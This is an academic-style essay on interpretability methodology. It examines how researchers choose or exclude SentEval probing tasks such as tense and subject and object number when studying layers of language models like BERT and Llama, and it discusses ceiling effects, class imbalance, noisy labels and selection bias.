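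To remove a property, they fitted a regression that predicts each word's vector from its sentence's label, then subtracted the prediction. The resulting vectors have no linear relationship with the label, except for a small amount that the regression may leave behind. Removing any of the properties significantly lowered the fit to the brain recordings, while removing a random label did not.

The probe scores look less impressive when we compare them with the class counts. Only 99 of the story's 1,119 sentences have a plural subject. The table shows, in percent, the score from always guessing the larger class and the range of probe scores across BERT's 12 layers.

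| | Tense | SubjNum | ObjNum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in each class | 837 and 282 | 1,020 and 99 | 1,008 and 111 |
| Always guessing the larger class | 74.8 | 91.2 | 90.1 |
| Probe before removal | 86.9–88.9 | 92.1–96.9 | 93.3–95.1 |
| Probe after removal | 42.6–59.3 | 48.6–55.5 | 47.3–54.6 |

At layer 1, the SubjNum probe beats this guess by only one point. If the probe made no errors on singular subjects, it would be right on 11 percent of the plural ones at layer 1 and 65 percent at the best layer. These percentages are approximate because they are calculated from sentence counts, while the probe scores are for words. The SentEval training classes are balanced, so the probes did not learn the story's proportions, but any leaning toward "singular" would still have raised their scores.

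The imbalance also makes the drop from about 95 to 50 percent after the removal look like a larger loss of information than it is. A new probe that learned only that most subjects in this story are singular would score 91 percent. Tense is more informative, since its probe beats the majority guess by at least 12 points.

The labels raise further doubts. Oota and colleagues gave every word in a sentence the same label, but BERT received only the current word and up to 20 words before it. The vector for the first word of a sentence can't contain the number of a subject or object that comes later. High scores on such words must come from how common singulars are overall or from earlier sentences. Every sentence also has an ObjNum label, although the sentences average only about seven words and many presumably have no direct object.

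Subject and object number were also hard to separate, because their labels correlated at 0.64 in the story. Removing subject number reduced average probe accuracy on object number from 94.3 to 70.6 percent. Oota and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes any information that correlates with the chosen property.

The random control doesn't solve this problem, because the random labels changed with every word, while the real labels stay the same throughout a sentence. Brain scans change slowly, so a label that lasts for several words could help predict them for reasons unrelated to grammar. Random labels that also stayed constant within each sentence would be a fairer control. The study shows that something associated with tense and number helps predict brain activity, but it doesn't establish that this is the tense of the main verb or the number of the subject, or that BERT uses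 either one.

### Do probe scores predict grammatical performance?

If probing measures grammatical knowledge, we might expect models with higher probe scores to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* with 32 models of up to 8 billion weights. They used three kinds of probe to predict a sentence's parse tree from its word vectors. They measured grammatical performance on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, by counting how often each model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

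None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. Scores on the structural probe, the best known of the three, accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy between models (p = 0.117). The probes did not predict accuracy on subject–verb agreement either. The one exception was the agreement of pronouns such as "herself" with the nouns they refer to, which two of the probes predicted to some extent. Agarwal and colleagues treat this result with caution because a control probe designed to ignore syntax predicted performance on irregular word forms.

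They also compared the structural probe's results with the model's on individual sentences from four difficult sets, two of them on subject–verb agreement. For each sentence, they checked whether the probe had found the crucial grammatical link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model had chosen the right sentence. In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40 to 60 percent of the time for most models. Chance alone could produce such figures, since two unrelated tests that each succeed 60 percent of the time would match in 52 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

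This is a good reason not to treat a probe score as a measure of how well a model handles grammar. But the findings only partly apply to Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum. Recovering a whole parse tree is a different task from reading one noun's number, and a SubjNum probe might be more closely related to agreement. With 32 models, the study could also miss a modest relationship, especially if most of them do well on BLiMP.

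The study by Agarwal and colleagues does not contradict the findings of Lasri and colleagues, because it compared scores between models and did not alter any vectors. A property can be essential to every model without explaining why one model does better than another. A ceiling effect on SubjNum would also make the models' scores nearly identical, so they could not predict differences in agreement errors.

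## How researchers decide which tasks to leave out

A researcher who wants to rank layers has a reason to drop a task with a ceiling effect, but dropping it may also remove evidence about the model. Cheng and colleagues provide the clearest example, because the tasks they dropped are directly relevant to one of their main claims.

### A peak in the middle layers

Their 2024 study, presented at ICLR in 2025, is mainly about geometry. They examined OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, in versions with 6.5 to 8 billion weights. Each vector in these models has 4,096 numbers, but the vectors for many different texts do not fill a 4,096-dimensional space. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to give a position on the sheet. The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is likewise the number of independent quantities needed to describe where a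 vector lies among its neighbors.

One can estimate it from distances. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as r to the power d. If r_k is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbor, a ball of radius r_2k holds twice as many points as one of radius r_k, so

(r_2k / r_k)^d ≈ 2, and therefore d ≈ log 2 / log(r_2k / r_k)

On a flat sheet, the ratio is about 1.41, which gives a dimension of 2. A ratio of 1.035 gives a dimension of about 20. Cheng and colleagues fitted a statistical version of this formula, usually with k around 32, to 20-token passages from novels, Wikipedia and a large mixed collection of text.

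The estimated dimensions were in the tens and peaked partway through each model. In most models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low throughout. In Pythia, the peak grew as training went on. Models that predicted text better tended to reach the peak earlier.

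Cheng and colleagues used probing tasks to find out what the layers at the peak do. Accuracy on sentence length fell sharply from about the start of the peak. Accuracy on word content fell in the early layers and tended to recover after the peak. On bigram shift, coordination inversion and odd man out, accuracy rose to near its maximum within the peak and then stayed fairly level. They conclude that the models turn from surface form to syntax and meaning at this stage. Their best evidence is OPT, whose peak comes late and whose accuracy on these three tasks also levels off late.

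### What the missing tasks could have shown

SentEval has two surface tasks and eight that Conneau and colleagues classed as syntactic or semantic. Cheng and colleagues kept both surface tasks but only three of the other eight. They dropped TopConst and TreeDepth because the results were hard to interpret, a problem they attributed to the automatic parses. They dropped Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum because of ceiling effects.

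They explain these last three in one sentence of an appendix, which mentions spurious correlations as a possibility. They report neither the excluded scores nor a test of this suspicion. Oddly, they suspect the *models* of picking up correlations in the data, although only the probe, which was trained on the labels, could have learned that the tense of the other verbs predicts those labels.

The missing scores matter because Cheng and colleagues describe the peak as an approximate border. They say the layers before it do poorly on syntactic and semantic tasks, while the layers from the peak onward do fairly well. A ceiling at every layer means high accuracy before the border too, so taken at face value, the scores on three of SentEval's five semantic tasks contradict the claim. The claim could still hold if those scores come from shortcuts, but if the early layers really do represent tense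 and number, it holds only for some kinds of linguistic information. The second possibility is plausible because English marks both properties on the word itself.

The three syntactic and semantic tasks that remain are also much alike. In each, the designers altered half the sentences, and the probe has to pick out the altered ones. Conneau and colleagues describe all three as tests of whether a sentence is anomalous. A network trained to predict text may detect that a word is unlikely without tracking subjects and objects. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that from the peak onward it is easy to detect that something is wrong with a sentence. The five dropped tasks instead test for a particular grammatical fact about an intact sentence.

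Other evidence in the study doesn't depend on this selection. Simple classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments also reached their final accuracy within the peak. Passages that are nearest neighbors at the peak are often far apart in the input layer, which suggests that the model has reorganized them by something other than their surface form. The exclusions don't affect the geometric finding, but they weaken the abstract's claim that the peak is the first "full linguistic abstraction" of the input, because three tests of anomaly can't show that an analysis is full.

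### The same selection in two later papers

In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026), Baroni, Cheng and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of matched sentences in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Harder sentences like "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" had a higher dimension than easier ones like "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", but only in layers up to about the peak. They locate this peak using ordinary text and treat it as a marker of deeper linguistic processing. To justify this use, they repeated the probing experiment with bigram shift, coordination inversion and odd man out. They describe the results as somewhat noisy but consistent with the earlier ones. They don't explain why they omitted the other tasks. Marco Baroni co-wrote this follow-up, the 2024 study and the 2018 paper that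 introduced the ten tasks.

They could test subject number with their own material. They filled sentence templates with singular and plural nouns at random, so the subject's number is known without a parser, and the other noun often differs from the subject in number. They would need to change the verbs, because "was" and "were" reveal the subject's number.

The 2026 study of brain recordings by Cheng and colleagues, which shares only its first author with the earlier study, relies even more heavily on the link between the peak and meaning. They used the layers of language and speech models to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. Across six text models, the rank correlation between a layer's intrinsic dimension and how well it predicted brain activity was 0.88 for brain scans and 0.83 for electrode recordings. A high dimension is not enough by itself, since random features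 with a high dimension predicted the scans with a correlation of only about 0.04, while the best model layers exceeded 0.1. Cheng and colleagues explain the result by proposing that the successful layers contain rich abstractions of meaning. For text models, part of their evidence comes from the same five probing tasks.

They cite both earlier papers for the use of SentEval, describe it as a number of classification tasks, and list the five they used. They don't mention that there are ten tasks or that they left out half of them. One of the figures groups bigram shift with the "semantic" tasks, although the task's designers classed it as syntactic.

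The original reason for the exclusions may not apply to the brain study. The ceilings appeared with 200-unit probes on models of around 7 billion weights, whereas the brain study used linear probes and included models as small as 125 million weights. Only a new run could show whether scores also reach a ceiling in that setup. The team estimates about an hour per model and task, so three more tasks on six models would have taken only about 18 hours.

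### Studies that kept tense or number

In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) used probe scores for a different purpose, to predict how well a model would do after further training on practical tasks such as recognizing paraphrases. They used seven SentEval tasks, including tense, subject number and object number, and 25 models. Five were ordinary pretrained models, and the other 20 were copies that they had deliberately damaged by training them on scrambled text.

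For each probing task, Zhu and colleagues used a regression to predict a model's performance on practical tasks from the probe's accuracy at each of the model's 12 layers. They compared the error with that of a regression on random numbers. The table shows the percentage by which the probe scores reduced the error, averaged over six practical tasks, for two sizes of probing dataset.

| Probing task | 1,200 sentences per class | 400 sentences per class |
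|---|---|---|
| ObjNum | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| SubjNum | 42.9 | 49.5 |
| BShift | 41.5 | 39.8 |
| CoordInv | 40.7 | 21.6 |
| TreeDepth | 38.6 | 35.6 |
| SOMO | 38.1 | 9.8 |
| Tense | 37.6 | 37.1 |

With the larger datasets, the tasks are too close to rank, given the uncertainty of about 15 percent that Zhu and colleagues report for regressions of this size. With the smaller datasets, subject number and object number are far ahead of coordination inversion and odd man out, both of which Cheng and colleagues kept.

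This doesn't show that the number tasks measure grammar. Most of the models were damaged copies, and a score that reflects only the majority cue could still distinguish a damaged model from an undamaged one. Zhu and colleagues also probed the first token's vector in fairly small models, a setting where earlier studies found no ceiling on these tasks. If every model had scored 98 percent, there would have been no variation for the regression to use. Whether to keep a task therefore depends partly on whether its scores vary across the models being studied.

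In *INDICSENTEVAL*, Aravapalli, Marreddy and colleagues (2024) built similar datasets for Hindi, Telugu, Marathi, Kannada, Urdu and Malayalam. They kept SubjNum and ObjNum, dropped Tense, and added tasks for the gender, number and person of the main verb because verbs in these languages differ so much from English ones. Accuracy on the number tasks varied with the layer, the model and the language.

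Aravapalli and colleagues also deleted words from the test sentences and divided the new accuracy by the old. After they deleted every noun, the probes retained 93 percent of their accuracy on SubjNum and 92 percent on ObjNum. The researchers rank these among the most resilient properties. But a probe that detects the number of the subject noun should fail when the noun is gone, which suggests that the probes were relying on something else. They may have used verb agreement, or benefited from an uneven mix of classes, since a probe that always predicts "singular" loses no accuracy when the nouns disappear. The ratio can also mislead when the original accuracy was low, because a fall from 54 percent to 50, which is chance, still counts as retaining 93 percent. Some of the datasets are also tiny, with 398 Hindi and 374 Urdu sentences for SubjNum.

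### Reasons that don't depend on the scores

Some researchers chose their tasks for reasons that did not depend on probe results. Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-PROBE*, made datasets from Wikipedia in English, French, German, Spanish and Russian. They dropped only TopConst, because sentences in an encyclopedia vary much less in structure than sentences in novels. They kept Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum, but restricted SubjNum to sentences with exactly one subject attached to the main verb. In English, six encoders had broadly similar patterns of scores on the Wikipedia data and the original data from novels, so the high scores are probably not peculiar to fiction.

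In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) had to consider what data were available for Turkish, Russian and Georgian. They favored tasks that need no labels, such as sentence length and bigram shift. They added SubjNum because most languages mark number and number is fairly easy to identify, but left it out for Georgian because the corpus lacked the necessary grammatical annotation. They also describe a Polish study that rejected bigram shift because word order may matter less in Polish.

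Eger and colleagues show why it is risky to treat a ceiling as a fixed property of a task. They compared the scores of seven encoders using four kinds of classifier and six training set sizes, from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences. For Naive Bayes, the correlation between the scores at two training sizes averaged about 0.6 and was as low as 0.2. For the other classifiers, the average was above 0.8. Changing the probe can therefore change which encoder looks best, and could also bring a score down from the ceiling.

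### Applying the criteria to every task

Researchers leave out tasks because of ceiling effects, doubtful labels, uneven classes, problems with comparability and limited resources. These reasons look less decisive when we apply them to the tasks researchers keep.

It can be reasonable to skip a task because it takes too long to run, and Cheng and colleagues say that each one took days in their 2024 study. Running time doesn't justify withholding scores, though, because they had to run the three tasks to see the ceilings. Uneven classes matter in new corpora, but they are no reason to drop a task from the original SentEval data, which the designers balanced. Keeping every task makes results easier to compare with those of Jawahar and colleagues and others, who ran all ten. However, tasks with the same name can differ between studies. Sentence length had six classes in 2018, five in the 2024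 study and three in the brain study.

The other two criteria depend on numbers, so the table compares the three dropped tasks with the three syntactic and semantic tasks that Cheng and colleagues kept. All figures are percentages from Conneau and colleagues. The last two columns give BiLSTM-max's scores before and after training on English-to-French translation.

| Task | Human bound | Averaged word vectors | Untrained | Trained |
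|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense (dropped) | 85.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| SubjNum (dropped) | 88.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| ObjNum (dropped) | 86.5 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| BShift (kept) | 98.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| SOMO (kept) | 81.2 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| CoordInv (kept) | 85.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

The kept tasks have one clear advantage, which is that an average of word vectors does little better than chance on them, so a high score requires more than knowing which words a sentence contains. Their data is not consistently better, however. Odd man out has the lowest human bound of all ten tasks. Crowd workers judged whether its sentences were acceptable, and they often disagreed with the label because a random replacement can make sense, as in an altered sentence where someone pulls out a large round onion instead of a cork.

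### An artifact in a task that researchers keep

Odd man out also fails the comparison with an untrained network. The untrained BiLSTM-max scored 73.3 percent. The same design scored between 73.2 and 73.6 percent after six of the seven kinds of training, and 62.1 percent after training on inference. We would have to drop this task too if we judged it by the standard that makes Tense look suspicious.

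Conneau and colleagues found this result puzzling. The random layers mark word positions, but the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence, so position alone shouldn't help. The researchers compared the untrained network with human judges and found opposite biases. People judged 62 percent of the sentences to be unaltered, though only 48 percent were. The network labeled 83 percent as altered, so it was right on at most 69 percent of that sample (the 52 percent that were altered, plus the 17 percent it labeled unaltered). The researchers could see no clear reason for its errors.

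The Naive Bayes baseline scored 38 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The words in a sentence therefore carry information about the label, but the associations learned in training tend to be reversed in the test data. A likely cause is that the designers, as a safeguard, never used the same replacement word in both the training and test data. A classifier learns to associate the training replacements with altered sentences, but in the test data those words appear only as part of the original text.

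This could affect comparisons between layers. A probe that relies on individual words would lose points on odd man out, and words are easiest to read in the early layers. Accuracy on odd man out might therefore rise toward the peak partly because this misleading word content fades. That is a conjecture, and averaged word vectors score slightly above chance, which suggests that any such effect is modest. But the 2024 study's case for dropping Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum was also a conjecture.

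The figures come from 2018 encoders, and a large transformer could solve odd man out in a completely different way. In the 2024 study, accuracy on the task varies by layer, which a constant advantage from the network's design would not explain. Probing untrained copies of the five models would help show whether the design accounts for some of the accuracy. Cheng and colleagues ran their probes with shuffled labels, but that control cannot detect such an artifact.

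### Choosing after seeing the results

A selection made after the scores are in can favor a hypothesis even if the researchers have no such intention. Consider a toy version of the claim about the peak. Suppose that the peak covers 14 of 32 layers and that the layer where a task reaches its maximum is random. Each task then has a probability of 14/32, or about 0.44, of supporting the claim by luck. If a researcher names three tasks in advance, the chance that all three support it is

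0.4375³ ≈ 0.08

If the researcher instead runs all eight syntactic and semantic tasks and may keep any three, the probability that at least three will fit is about 0.76.

Cheng and colleagues gave a reason for each task they excluded, and none of the reasons was that the task failed to fit their pattern. The pattern also appeared in all five models and in two other sizes of Pythia, so luck is unlikely to explain the results on the three tasks they kept. Testing more models doesn't solve the selection problem, though, because every replication used the same three tasks. The replications support the claim about those tasks but provide no evidence about tense, number or tree depth.

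Researchers who use a ceiling criterion will also tend to conclude that linguistic information first appears in a later layer than it does. The criterion removes tasks that are easy at every layer, which are the tasks most likely to show that early layers already contain such information. The remaining tasks either get easier with depth or stay difficult throughout.

### Alternatives to leaving a task out

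The simplest alternative to leaving tasks out is to report every score, with baselines. Cheng and colleagues could have printed the three flat curves in the appendix where they explain the exclusions. Readers could then have seen the exact height of each curve, which would have been especially informative for Tense, and whether the curves were flat from the first layer or only from the third or fourth.

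Scoring the conflict sentences separately would test the suspicion directly. That score can't replace the score on the full test set, because a probe that reversed the majority cue would get every conflict sentence right. Researchers should report both scores.

Researchers can also set a rule before they look at the results. When comparing layers, they could leave out any task where the gap between the best and worst layer is below a set minimum. At 97 percent accuracy on 10,000 sentences, the standard error of a score is 0.17 points. Among 32 layers, chance alone would produce a gap of about four standard errors, or 0.7 points, if the errors were independent. A minimum of one point for every task would therefore be reasonable.

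For claims about sentence structure, a second part of the rule could require a trained network to beat both averaged word vectors and an untrained copy of itself by at least three points. On the 2018 scores in the table above, this would remove Tense and odd man out, and keep SubjNum, ObjNum, coordination inversion and, by a tenth of a point, bigram shift. The threshold is arbitrary and other encoders would give other results, but a researcher who adopted it in advance could not be accused of choosing convenient tasks.

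Finally, researchers can replace an easy task with a harder one on the same property. Eger and colleagues added a task where the probe must detect subject-verb disagreement, as in "They works together". They expected it to be difficult because the subject and verb can be far apart. But it is another test of anomaly, so it complements SubjNum and can't fully replace it.

### A decision for each task

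Suppose a new study has the same aim as the 2024 one, and all three tasks again reach about 97 percent at every layer.

Tense should stay out of the main comparison between layers because its scores are too close together and the majority cue could account for most of them. The authors should still report the Tense curve and score the 480 or so conflict sentences separately. One person could check their labels in about four hours, at half a minute per sentence. If accuracy on these sentences is high from the first layers, the claim that linguistic abstraction begins at the peak needs to be qualified. If accuracy is low at first and rises at the peak, Tense becomes some of the best evidence for that claim, and leaving it out entirely would hide that evidence.

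SubjNum should stay in, with separate scores for the conflict sentences. The majority cue is too unreliable in those sentences to explain a score of 97 percent. The labels are a bigger worry, because a probe that scores so far above the label bound must be repeating many of the parser's mistakes. Before drawing any conclusion, researchers should correct the labels in a sample of the test set, starting with names that end in "s", and score the probe again on it.

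Researchers should treat ObjNum the same way, but also check whether the probe relies on articles. They can score the probe separately on sentences in which the object follows "the" or a possessive such as "her", which fit singular and plural nouns equally well. If accuracy on the conflict sentences in that group is high at every layer, they should report that object number is easy to read from the first layer, even though the flat curve gives no information about the peak.
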